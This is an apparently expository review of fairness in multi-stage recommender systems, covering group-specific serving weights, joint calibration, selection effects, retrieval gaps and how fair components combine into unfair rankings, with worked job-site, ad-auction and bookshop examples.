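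| Nurses | 4 | 12 | 0.35 | B |

If the site uses the average preferences within each trade, nurses see job B. Group 0's average utility rises from 0.20 to 0.26, group 1's falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the gap narrows from 0.30 to 0.23. But the eight construction workers in group 0 gain nothing, and the four nurses in group 1 each lose 0.20. Personalisation has helped the nurses in group 0, whose trade is typical of their group, at the expense of the nurses in group 1.

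More detailed covariates would reduce these errors by revealing group membership more accurately, but using them would bring back the legal doubt that Lipton and colleagues raise about rules that infer a person's group from other data.

### The case for and against group-specific weights

The legal objection to group-specific weights is that they look like disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues reply to a similar objection in hiring and admissions, where some methods use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions. They prove that, when each group's selection rate is fixed, the most accurate rule ranks people within each group by their chance of success and applies a separate cut-off to each group. A rule that cannot use group membership can at best match that accuracy.

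They also show who is worse off because of the difference. In their artificial hiring data, only work experience mattered to past employers, and women had less of it on average. A group-blind method brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and favoured long-haired men. The researchers then took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, added artificial discrimination against women and applied the same method. Among the test applicants, it turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women whose other characteristics resembled men's. The construction workers in group 0 are in a similar position to the short-haired women, except that they miss out on a benefit rather than lose one they had.

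This reasoning suits serving weights in two respects. Lipton and colleagues want predictions to stay accurate and social aims to enter at the decision stage, and changing the weights does this. Places on a degree course are limited, but a site can show one posting to any number of people, so showing job B to group 0 takes nothing directly from group 1.

Other parts of the argument transfer less well. The proof assumes complete knowledge of how outcomes depend on people's characteristics, while a platform doesn't know what its groups prefer. Group-specific weights also treat each person as an average member of her group. If someone in group 0 shares group 1's preferences, she is shown job B under the weights in the third row of the first table, and her utility is 0.30 instead of the 0.50 she would get from job A. The proof also establishes only that ignoring group membership has a drawback,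 not that using it is lawful, and Lipton and colleagues accept that in some settings people may see unequal treatment as discrimination in itself.

A site could avoid much of this dispute by asking users what they want. If it asked each job seeker whether she was looking around or needed work soon, her answer would become part of X. Two people with the same work history could then see different jobs without the site using their sex. This would also serve people whose preferences are unusual for their group.

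### Learning what users value

Without such answers, a platform has to infer preferences from behaviour, and in the model of Hsu and colleagues, clicks and applications alone are not enough to do this. Behaviour given X does not depend on group in that model, so the logs would look the same whether group 0 valued applications four times as much as clicks or clicks four times as much as applications. An auditor who relies on clicks has the same problem. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017) uses the number of clicks on a page to represent satisfaction with a competitor to Bing, because the researchers had no more detailed signals. In the two-job example, both groups click on job A 60% of the time, so such an audit would find them equally satisfied.

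If groups respond differently to the same posting, as Hsu and colleagues themselves suggest, clicks may carry some information about preferences. Assuming equal behaviour isolates the effect of preferences, but it also means the platform cannot detect those preferences.

The platform could get around this problem by recording later outcomes by group, such as whether a job seeker returns to the site or is still in the job six months later. These must not be among the outcomes that the model assumes to be equal across groups, or they would be uninformative too. Hsu and colleagues recommend user research broken down by group, which could show how much people value clicks relative to applications, but not how to weigh one person's benefit against another's.

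*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for learning weights from later outcomes at the social media company ShareChat. The platform varies the weights at random and records a long-term result such as retention (whether users keep coming back). To predict how a new way of setting the weights would perform, the method counts a logged result more heavily if the new way would have been likely to choose the same weights. The random variation is essential because logs from a single fixed setting contain no information about other settings. The method learns one overall objective, but an analyst could apply it to each group separately.

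The smaller group would be harder to learn about. If group 0 makes up 20% of users and results vary equally within both groups, the margin of error for group 0 is twice as wide as for group 1, and the platform needs four times as long to measure group 0's results with the same precision. Long-term outcomes also respond weakly to changes in a recommender. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) addresses this difficulty with short-term substitutes, which were eight times as sensitive as the long-term measure in experiments on a large recommendation system.

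A substitute chosen for the whole population can also hide the minority's preferences. Moving everyone from job B to job A doubles clicks and raises average utility from 0.30 to 0.44, so clicks look like a good substitute for utility. But the same move lowers group 0's utility from 0.30 to 0.20.

Even with enough data, the weights a platform learns depend on the outcome it chooses. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Taobao's system, which learns how to combine 17 predicted scores into an extra score for ranking. When the goal was the number of clicks over four days, the system put 99.9% of the weight on the predicted chance of a click. That share fell to 53% when the goal was the number of purchases and to 40% when it was the value of sales. In a 41-day test, the version that aimed at sales value raised it by 0.36% compared with a conventional predictor of sales. But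 sales value is the shop's objective, and a shopper who spends more is not necessarily better off. Zhang and colleagues also warn that unmeasured differences between users may bias the estimates behind the weights.

Retention has a similar weakness on a job site. Someone who urgently needs work may return every day whatever the site shows her. Her return visits would then be weak evidence of her preferences, although she may have the most at stake.

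### Alternatives to equal utility

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, object to equal utility because it requires comparing utility between people and lowers utility whenever some people's best options are worth more than others'. They propose envy-freeness, which requires that no user would get more utility from someone else's recommendations than from her own. Each user's own preferences determine the value of both sets of recommendations, so there is no need to compare utility between people.

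In tests on music-listening and film-rating data, with a model filling in the missing preferences, pushing the system towards equal utility cut total utility by 10% for music and 5% for films. It also left 61% of music listeners and 13% of film viewers envying someone by more than 0.05, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. Giving each person the best recommendations for them produced no envy.

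However, envy-freeness cannot detect the harm that shared weights do to group 0. If everyone sees job A, nobody can envy another user's recommendations, and all three measures of envy that Rampisela lists are zero. In an experiment by Do and colleagues, a model so simple that it gave everyone the same recommendations also produced no envy. If the site personalises by trade, construction workers in group 0 envy the nurses, because they would rather see the nurses' job. An envy audit would therefore pass the site with shared weights and fail the personalised one, although the personalised site serves group 0 better.

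*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (Zhang, Fang and Sun, 2027) argues that users whose data contribute more to training should get recommendations at least as good as those of users who contribute less, and that similar contributors should get similar quality. This replaces equality between all users as the goal. The paper presents the rule as a complement to protections for demographic groups, with a minimum quality for everyone. But one of its three indicators of contribution is how well the model already fits a user's behaviour, so a minority with unusual tastes could score low on it for the same reason that the system serves them badly.

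Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, keep the goal of equality but apply it to a different measure. Their score is how prominently a ranking displays the items a user interacts with, divided by the most prominent display possible for that user. A score of 1 means no ranking could do better, so the score is closer to a shortfall from the best possible ranking than to a difference in utility. They require the average score to be equal between groups, both overall and within each category of items.

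Their simulated job site shows why the categories matter. Men and women had the same interests, but the training data left out some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative ones. The resulting rankings served women worse on managerial jobs and men worse on administrative jobs. These gaps cancelled out, so the site met the overall requirement without any correction. Requiring equality within each category brought the gaps close to zero but lowered utility for both groups, because the only way to close them with the available rankings was to make the order more random.

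To limit such losses, Taturyan and colleagues add a utility target for each category. In a test on film ratings, with targets at 90% of the original level, the method narrowed the gap between women and men in all six genres and changed the utility of each genre by less than 10%. They acknowledge that a gap within a category may partly reflect how often each group is interested in that category. Their method uses group membership to choose a mixture of rankings but not to serve one, so it still cannot treat users with the same X differently.

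It also measures utility only from interactions, and counts a click the same as an application. In the two-job example, members of the two groups who have the same X are equally likely to interact with each job, so their expected scores are the same. The measure therefore shows no gap between them, even if they value clicks and applications differently.

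## Theory: gaps that come from calibration and from candidate retrieval

Groups can get unequal utility even when they value every outcome alike and every scoring model passes its fairness test. This can happen when the serving layer adds up several scores, because each can be correct on average while their sum is misleading. It can also happen when the retrieval step drops the best postings for one group before the scoring models receive them.

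### When the true preferences are the right weights

In the earlier examples with accurate models, using a group's own preferences as serving weights gave that group its best posting. Hsu and colleagues generalise this in Lemma 2.3. A serving layer maximises the user's expected utility if its weights are the user's true preferences or any positive multiple of them. The lemma holds only under a condition on the scores.

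Given a posting's scores, its expected utility is

Σ_k α*_k · E[Y_k | f_1, …, f_K]

while the serving layer calculates Σ_k α*_k f_k. These two sums are equal if, for every outcome k,

E[Y_k | f_1, …, f_K] = f_k

which is joint calibration. The usual test of a single model checks only that E[Y_k | f_k] = f_k. Under joint calibration, people must click on 30% of the postings with a click score of 0.3 and an application score of 0.05, and also on 30% of those with a click score of 0.3 and an application score of 0.20.

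### Two calibrated models and a bad choice

Suppose city and rural job seekers all value a click at 0.5 and an application at 0.5. They can apply straight from the list, so an application does not require a click. The site has equal numbers of two kinds of posting, L and H. The application model scores L at 0.2 and H at 0.4, which are the true application probabilities for every job seeker. The click model scores every posting at 0.5.

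| | Click score | Application score | Total | True click rate, city | True click rate, rural | Utility, city | Utility, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

When the site has one posting of each kind to choose from, it shows H to everybody. City seekers get 0.45, the most they could get, but rural seekers get 0.30, although L would have given them 0.50.

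An auditor who tests the models one at a time finds nothing wrong. Rural seekers click on 80% of L postings and 20% of H postings, which averages 50%, so the click model is calibrated for them as well as for city seekers. It gives every posting the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 in both groups. The application model also performs identically in both. No platform would launch such a crude click model, but a better one can have the same defect if it misses something that, in one group only, makes people click less on the postings they apply to more.

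This can happen only if city and rural seekers differ in their covariates, because in the model of Hsu and colleagues there is no gap between people with the same X when preferences are equal. The gap of 0.15 therefore comes from the outer terms of the three-term split, and the platform must already have the data it needs to close the gap, which the click model is not using.

Suppose engineers now correct the click score by looking at both scores together, but without separating the groups. If the groups are equally large, people click on 65% of L postings and 35% of H postings. The totals become 0.425 for L and 0.375 for H, so the site switches everyone to L. The scores are now jointly calibrated for the whole population, and average utility rises from 0.375 to 0.425. But rural seekers get 0.50 and city seekers 0.35, so the gap is as large as before and now favors rural seekers. If rural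 seekers make up less than a third of users, H still ranks first and rural seekers gain nothing from the correction.

If the scores are jointly calibrated within each group, each group sees its best posting, which is H for city seekers and L for rural seekers. A gap of 0.05 remains because L is worth more to rural seekers than H is to city seekers.

An appendix to *From Models to Systems* describes earlier work, led by co-author DiCiccio, on calibrating the weighted sum instead of the separate scores. For rural seekers, H has a total of 0.45 and a true utility of 0.30, while L has a total of 0.35 and a true utility of 0.50. Testing the total separately for each group would therefore expose the problem with one comparison per posting type. The result holds only for the weights tested, so the platform would have to repeat the test whenever it changed them.

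### The scores of competing postings

The proof of Lemma 2.3 conditions only on a posting's own scores. But whether the site shows a posting also depends on its competitors' scores, which can carry information about that posting too. In the next example, clicks are the only outcome, morning and evening visits are equally common, and the site can show job D or job E.

| | Score of D | True click rate of D | Score and true click rate of E | Job shown |
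|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | E |
| Evening | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | D |

Job D's score is calibrated, since 0.4 is the average of 0.6 and 0.2, and job E's scores are exact. With only one outcome, a posting has no other scores, so joint calibration in the proof's sense holds automatically. Yet the site shows the worse job on every visit. Users click 35% of the time, but would click 40% of the time if the site always showed D or always showed E.

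Members of another group click on job D 40% of the time at any hour. The same scores pick the better job for them on every visit, and they click 45% of the time. Both groups care only about clicks, and the click model is calibrated in both, but there is still a gap of 0.10. To guarantee the best choice, each score must be correct given all the scores the serving layer compares, including those of the competing postings.

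### What choosing the highest score does to calibration

Advertising researchers have studied a related problem, because an ad platform that overestimates clicks may overcharge its advertisers. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two ads, each with a true click rate of 0.5. A model learns the rates from limited data and predicts 0.4 or 0.6 for each ad with equal probability. Its predictions are correct on average. But the system picks the ad with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the winning prediction averages 0.55.

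Choosing the ad with the highest score does not make a calibrated model miscalibrated. The model in this example is unbiased for each ad but not calibrated in the sense used here, because ads it scores at 0.6 get clicks only half the time. A calibration test would detect this before any selection. If 60% of the ads scored at 0.6 did get a click, the rate would still be 60% among those chosen by score. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012) explains that selection based only on the score cannot change how often the outcome follows a given score.

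A serving layer that adds several scores does not meet this condition. Between two postings with the same click score, it prefers the one with the higher application score. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive the error that such selection causes. Let A be 1 if an item survives selection and 0 if it does not. Take all the items to which a calibrated model gives the score s. Among the survivors, the outcome rate differs from s by

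Cov(Y − s, A) / Pr(A = 1)

where both quantities refer to items with that score.

In the example with L and H, every posting has a click score of 0.5, and only the H postings, which are half of the total, are shown. For rural seekers the covariance is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15. Dividing by 0.5, the share of postings shown, gives −0.30, so rural seekers click on 20% of the postings they see, compared with a score of 50%. For city seekers the covariance is zero and the score stays correct. The click model therefore passes a calibration test for both groups on all postings, but fails for rural seekers on the postings shown.

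Somani and colleagues measured the effect in Microsoft's search advertising. Their model predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search according to a fixed set of criteria, so they could check its scores even for ads that nobody saw. In the two regions they studied, the model's average calibration error was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points before filters removed some of the ads, and 7.8 and 8.1 points afterward. Almost all the change came from the covariance term, because the remaining ads were less relevant than other ads with the same scores.

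In a simulation on a public advertising log, they also varied which features the selecting model could use. Selection shifted the average error by less than one percentage point when the selecting model used the same features as the scoring model, and by about seven points when it had features that the scoring model lacked.

This is strong evidence that selection can damage calibration in a real system. The study doesn't show that selection harms some groups of people more than others, because it compared regions rather than demographic groups, and the damage was about equal in both regions.

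*Lost in the Funnel* corrects this by recalibrating the scores on the items that survive. In a live test, this cut the error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The platform showed fewer ads, and people clicked on a larger share of them. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (2024) takes a similar approach for ordinary recommenders, where standard calibration can reduce the error over all items but still leave the top few miscalibrated. In one of its comparisons, a calibrator fitted to the top items reduced their error from 0.086 to 0.016.

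Correcting a score on the selected items does not always improve the selection. If engineers recalibrated the click model on the postings that rural seekers saw, every score of 0.5 would become 0.2, for both L and H. The totals would fall to 0.20 and 0.30, and the platform would still choose H. Its estimate of what rural seekers get, 0.30, would then be correct, but they would get no more than before. To change the choice, the correction has to treat L and H differently, which means using the application score too.

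### Noisier scores for one group

Two groups can both have calibrated scores that differ in how much information they contain. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the amount by which a system overestimates the best-scored of N items:

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_N

Here V is the variance of the error in the scores, λ is the share of the scores' variance that reflects true quality, and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 items, m_N is about 2.5.

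Suppose the quality of postings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for everyone, and the errors are normal too. If λ is 0.8 for the majority, the site overestimates the posting it picks for them by 0.56. If λ is only 0.5 for a minority with less training data, the overestimate is 1.77. Shrinking the minority's scores towards the average removes the overestimate and makes the scores calibrated, but it doesn't change their order, so the site still picks the same posting. The posting it picks is 2.24 standard deviations better than average for the majority and 1.77 for the minority.

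Once the engineers had shrunk the scores, a calibration test would miss this gap, but comparing AUCs would detect it because noisier scores rank postings less accurately.

### How much calibration a platform can afford

A forecast of several outcomes is fully calibrated if, whenever it gives a particular list of predictions, the average outcomes match every prediction in the list. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone with such a forecast can do no better than act as if it were correct. However, the amount of data needed to calibrate an existing model fully, without making it less accurate, grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. A job site that compares 250 postings on two outcomes each has 500 predictions per visit, so full calibration is not feasible.

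*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a weaker condition, decision calibration, which requires predictions to be right on average only among the cases in which they lead to the same decision. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the best policy for a decision maker who assumes the worst about everything the calibration guarantee leaves open is still to act as if the predictions were correct. Another policy may do better in the actual circumstances.

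Decision calibration would catch the error in the L and H example if an auditor tested for it among rural seekers alone. The site always decides to show them H, and in those cases the click model predicts 0.5 for both postings, but the true rates are 0.2 for H and 0.8 for L. But the site never shows them L, so it has no record of how often they would click on it. Microsoft's researchers could avoid this problem because they judged relevance without using clicks. A job site would have to show some postings at random, or ask people about postings it had not recommended.

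Decision calibration also doesn't make groups equal by itself. If it holds only on average over all users, predictions can be too high for one group and too low for another, and the errors can cancel out. Kiyani and colleagues point out that one set of predictions can be decision-calibrated for many decision makers at once. A platform could therefore require decision calibration for each group's own preferences, but it would also have to check the predictions within each group.

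### Postings that the scoring models never receive

Retrieval can cause a gap even if every score is perfect. Suppose applications are the only outcome that matters, and the catalogue contains a posting that every user has a 40% chance of applying to. Retrieval keeps that posting for accountants but drops it for drivers, whose best remaining posting has a 20% chance. The scoring models predict the chances for all remaining postings exactly, and the serving layer picks the best one for each user, so accountants get a posting with a 40% chance of an application and drivers get one with a 20% chance.

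An audit of the application model would show no error in either group, because the auditor can test the model only on postings it scored. Better weights would not help the drivers. As in the calibration examples, the gap arises only if the groups differ in X.

The shortfall from the previous section therefore has two parts. The first is the difference between the best posting in the catalogue and the best one that retrieval keeps. The second is the difference between the best one kept and the one shown. New weights and better scoring models can reduce only the second part. In this example, the drivers' whole shortfall of 0.20 comes from retrieval.

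### Testing Theorem 3.3

Hsu and colleagues measure a group's retrieval quality as the amount of positive response that the best retrieved posting would get, averaged over the group's users. Every kind of outcome counts equally, so a posting that a user would click on but not apply for counts as 1, and so does one that she would apply for without clicking. In Theorem 3.3, they use the difference in retrieval quality between two groups to set a lower bound on the utility gap. If the theorem were right, better retrieval for one group would guarantee it a lead that later steps could not remove.

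The proof takes an upper bound on each group's utility, which depends on that group's retrieval quality, and subtracts one bound from the other. This does not give a lower bound on the difference in utility. For example, if one worker earns at most £50,000 and another at most £30,000, the first may still earn less than the second.

A small example shows that the conclusion can be false, not just that the proof can fail. Suppose everyone values a click at 1 and an application at 10, and retrieval keeps only one posting per user, which leaves no choice for the later steps. Accountants always click on their posting and never apply. Drivers apply for theirs half the time, directly from the list without clicking, and otherwise do nothing.

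| | Retrieval quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Drivers | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Accountants have twice the retrieval quality but a fifth of the utility. If everyone valued an application at 2 instead of 10, both groups would get a utility of 1, so there would be no gap.

The claim holds if we also assume that every outcome has the same value and that the scoring models predict each outcome exactly. With exact predictions, the serving layer always finds the retrieved posting with the most outcomes. Utility then equals retrieval quality multiplied by the value of one outcome, so the utility gap equals the quality gap multiplied by that same value.

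Even when values are equal, the group with better retrieval can still get less utility if prediction is not exact. Suppose only applications count and retrieval keeps two postings per user. Each accountant would apply for exactly one of her two postings, but the application model cannot distinguish them and scores both at 0.5. Retrieval quality for accountants is therefore 1, but their utility is 0.5. Among drivers, 80% would apply for either of their postings and 20% would apply for neither, so their retrieval quality and utility are both 0.8.

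Both assumptions are far from the situation that *From Models to Systems* describes. The paper is about users who value outcomes differently, and no platform can predict with certainty whether someone will click. These objections apply to the theorem in the preprint. Hsu and colleagues published a later version in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, under a slightly different title. Its abstract refers to "formal insights" about model-level fairness and does not state a bound for retrieval.

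A group's average utility cannot exceed its retrieval quality multiplied by the largest preference weight. In the example with weights of 1 and 10, this ceiling is 10 for accountants and 5 for drivers. An auditor can get a lower bound on the gap by subtracting one group's ceiling from the utility the other group actually receives. If accountants were getting 7, drivers would be at least 2 behind, whatever the later steps did for them. Weighting the outcomes by users' true preferences would give a tighter ceiling, but the platform would first have to learn those preferences.

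### Guarantees for the first step

A platform can also try to prevent a retrieval gap. Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, design a first step that keeps enough relevant items from each group of items. Their example is a shop that wants to give small businesses fair exposure. If the first step selects too few of their relevant products, the candidate set is, in their words, "irrecoverably unfair".

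The platform chooses a target, such as an average of ten relevant products from small businesses per search. The method uses past clicks to cautiously estimate how many relevant products are in the top 50 from small businesses, then the top 51, and so on. It keeps the smallest number of products for which this estimate meets the target. To account for trying many numbers, one version of the rule uses a stricter confidence level for each. The other requires the estimate to stay above the target for every larger number too.

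The guarantee holds even if the model that ranks the products is biased against small businesses. Their relevant products are then further down the list, so the method keeps more candidates. Scoring the extra candidates in later steps takes time, which gives the platform a reason to improve the model. The guarantee assumes that keeping the largest number of products the platform allows would be enough. In tests on a Microsoft dataset of search results, only the two versions of this method consistently selected enough relevant items from every group.

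*FairSync*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), simulates how much the first step constrains the second. The simulation used Amazon shopping data and varied how many items of each category the first step kept. The second step was an idealised ranker that gave the least-shown category as much exposure as possible. Even so, the less exposure a category got in the first step, the less it got in the final recommendations.

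Both papers concern item-side fairness. They protect sellers or product categories, so a system could meet their targets while giving one group of shoppers poor recommendations. The reasoning behind the guarantee could extend to users if a platform estimated how many relevant postings an average visit retrieves for each group. This would still be a count of relevant postings, not a measure of utility, and an average could hide users who get none. To meet the target, the platform could keep more candidates only for the group that retrieval serves badly, which would require using group membership, or keep more for everyone, which would avoid that but add computation to every visit.

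## Theory: fair components that combine into an unfair ranking of items

Research on combining fair components predates *From Models to Systems*, but most of it concerns the people an algorithm classifies or the items it ranks, not the viewers. Fair components can combine to serve one group of applicants or authors worse than another, even if all the applicants want an interview and all the authors want their books near the top of the list.

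### Two advertisers and one slot

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from the rule that similar individuals should get similar treatment. They make this exact by giving each task, such as advertising a job, a distance from 0 to 1 between any two people, which measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for that task. An advertiser is fair if its chances of bidding on two people differ by no more than the distance between them.

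Suppose Anna and Ruth are equally suited to a job. The distance between them for that task is zero, so a fair job advertiser must bid on both with the same probability, say 0.5. A seller of household goods bids on Anna with probability 0.6 and on Ruth with probability 0.2, because Anna is more likely to buy. The seller is also fair, as long as the distance between Anna and Ruth for household goods is at least 0.4. The page has one ad slot, the advertisers decide independently, and the seller wins whenever both bid.

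| | Seller bids | Job advertiser bids | Chance of seeing the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Ruth is twice as likely as Anna to see the job ad, although the job advertiser treats them identically. The same calculation proves the general case. If the seller bids on the two women with probabilities p_u and p_v, and the job advertiser bids on each with probability p′, their chances of seeing the job ad differ by

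(1 − p_u)p′ − (1 − p_v)p′ = (p_v − p_u)p′

Fairness requires this difference to be zero. It is zero only if the seller bids equally often on both women or the job advertiser never bids.

A different tie-breaking rule can reduce the difference. If a coin toss decides whenever both advertisers bid, Anna sees the job ad with probability 0.35 and Ruth with probability 0.45. If the job ad always wins, both see it with probability 0.5. But then the household goods ad may be shown unfairly, because two people who are equally likely to buy household goods may differ in how well they suit the job. Dwork and Ilvento's Theorem 1 shows that under any tie-breaking rule, some pair of advertisers who are each fair on their own will produce an unfair result together, provided that each task has at least one pair of people who are neither identical nor maximally different.

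The theorem proves only that each rule has at least one bad pair of advertisers, not that such pairs are common. Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common, and cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker. In that study, ads for science and technology careers were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly, because other advertisers competed heavily for some groups' attention.

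An advertiser who responds to such a gap by bidding more often on the group it reaches too rarely can hide the problem without solving it. Suppose a job advertiser bids on 40% of qualified men and women, half of the women are new mothers, and a seller of household goods outbids it for every new mother. The job ad then reaches 40% of men but only 20% of women. If the advertiser doubles its bidding rate for women, the ad reaches 40% of women overall, the same share as men. But it now reaches 80% of the women who are not new mothers and still none of those who are. Dwork and Ilvento point out that an employer's data are unlikely to record who is a parent, so the employer may be unable to identify the group it is missing.

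### A repair and its cost

Dwork and Ilvento's repair, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition. The platform picks one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and only that advertiser then decides whether to bid. If the platform picks the seller and the job advertiser equally often, Anna and Ruth each see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They see the household ad with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. In general, the repair takes the difference in how likely an advertiser is to bid for two people and multiplies it by the chance that the platform picks that advertiser. This cannot increase the difference, so a fair advertiser stays fair.

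The repair doesn't require the platform to know the distances or the advertisers to coordinate, but it leaves more slots empty. Under the original rule, Anna saw some ad 80% of the time and Ruth 60%. With the repair, those rates fall to 55% and 35%. Ruth also becomes less likely to see the job ad, so part of the equality comes from showing it to her less often.

Later work on ad auctions reduces this loss but gives a narrower guarantee. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) defines fairness within and between categories of ads, drawing on individual fairness and envy-freeness. One of its methods shows each ad with a probability proportional to its bid, but when there are many advertisers, the low bids together can leave little chance of showing the best ad. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*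 (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) avoids this by giving every ad a display probability of 1, then reducing these probabilities, mostly for lower bids, until they sum to 1. At one setting, this method keeps at least three quarters of the value of always showing the highest bidder's ad, regardless of the number of advertisers.

With that setting, if every advertiser's bids on two users differ by at most a factor of λ, the users' chances of seeing any given ad differ by at most 1 − 1/λ². For bids within 10% of each other, the limit is 0.17. If one advertiser bids three times as much for Anna as for Ruth, the limit rises to 0.89, which is almost no protection. The method stops an auction from turning small differences in bids into large differences in the ads people see. It does not help two people who are alike for one advertiser and very different for another, which is the situation in Dwork and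 Ilvento's proof.

### Repeated chances and screening in stages

Unfairness can also arise without competition. Dwork and Ilvento consider two students who apply to the same two colleges. Each college admits the first student with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01, and this difference of 0.49 matches the difference in their ability. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 0.75 and 0.02, a difference of 0.73. Each college is fair on its own, but a student who needs only one place is affected by the combined chance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar effect when several AI systems make decisions about the same people. Small disadvantages can add up if they fall on the same group each time, or cancel out if the systems coordinate.

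In a screening pipeline, each stage passes on only some of the people it receives. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) study a company that first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire. They measure fairness by equal opportunity, which requires qualified people in every group to have the same chance of success. They allow the company to favour a minority by a chosen factor at each stage, and prove that the two factors multiply.

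In one example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. If the company makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview and then treats all interviewees equally, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires an average of 1.5 and 0.5. If it instead selects interviewees equally and makes the minority interviewees three times as likely to be hired, it interviews 18 majority and 2 minority applicants, but the average numbers of hires are the same.

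The multiplication works only if fairness at both stages is defined among people who are qualified for the job. The interview stage may instead define it among people with a good CV. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified, and 80 of the men but only 40 of the women have a good CV because fewer women had help writing one. The company interviews everyone with a good CV, so the first stage is fair by its own standard. Of the qualified people it interviews, it hires half of the men and half of the women, so the second stage is fair too. The company has then hired 40 qualified men and 20 qualified women.

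Hsu and colleagues see the same risk in recommenders. Engineers may train candidate retrieval to find postings that people click on, while the serving layer puts most weight on applications. Retrieval can then predict clicks equally well for two groups and still drop the postings that one group would apply for.

Even when both stages use the same standard of fairness, the combined result can be unfair if the second stage compares people only with others who passed the first. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves this with an example. Suppose a company divides its staff into ten teams and picks one at random for a project. Everyone has a one-in-ten chance of joining, so the first stage is fair. The company then promotes every member of the chosen team if it is team 3, and nobody otherwise. The second stage also passes its test, because it treats all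 members of the chosen team alike. But people in team 3 are always promoted if they join the project, while people in the other teams never are, however similar they are to those in team 3.

A more realistic example is a company that promotes only the best performer in each team and always pairs minority employees with a more qualified colleague from the majority. It may do this out of malice or to give everyone a mentor. Either way, minority employees are much less likely to be promoted.

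*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes from such results that an analysis of bias must cover the whole system. Dwork and colleagues agree that testing the whole pipeline would catch this kind of unfairness, but they see two drawbacks. The test does not show the designers of one stage what to change, and its result holds only for the exact combination tested, so an employer that changed its pay policy would have to test again. They propose making the first stage robust instead. If similar people have similar chances of joining each kind of team, the outcome is fair under a family of later policies, and the designers of the first stage need only a description of that family. A large recommender has a similar problem, since different teams of engineers keep changing its models and weights.

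### Four books

Recommenders usually combine scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, study this case at Google. Their first measure is exposure. Each position in a ranking has a value that falls from top to bottom, and a group's exposure is the total value of the positions its items hold. For two groups of equal size, the exposure gap is

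|Exposure(A) − Exposure(B)| / (Exposure(A) + Exposure(B))

It is 0 when exposure is equal and 1 when one group has all of it. The measure ignores how relevant the items are.

In their example, a bookshop ranks books by expected rating. It multiplies the chance that a user clicks on a book by the rating the user would give after clicking. The last column shows the result of adding the two scores instead.

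| Book | Author | Click score | Rating score | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 3 | White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 4 | White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

Ranking by either score alone puts non-white authors first and last and white authors in the two middle places, so each group has one book in the top half and one in the bottom half. Ranking by the product of the two scores puts both white authors on top. If only the top half of the list gets exposure, the exposure gap between the groups is 0 for each score and 1 for the product.

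Whether each score is fair on its own depends on how exposure falls down the list. If the second, third and fourth positions receive a half, a third and a quarter of the first position's exposure, each score alone gives non-white authors more exposure, with a gap of 0.20. The product of the scores gives white authors more, with a gap of 0.44. Multiplying the scores still changes the outcome greatly, but the individual scores are already unfair.

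The example also depends on multiplying the scores, because their sums all tie at 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms, so their results apply to systems that add logarithms. A small change to the white authors' books gives an example for a serving layer that adds the scores themselves.

| Book | Author | Click score | Rating score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
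| 1 | Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | White | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 4 | White | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

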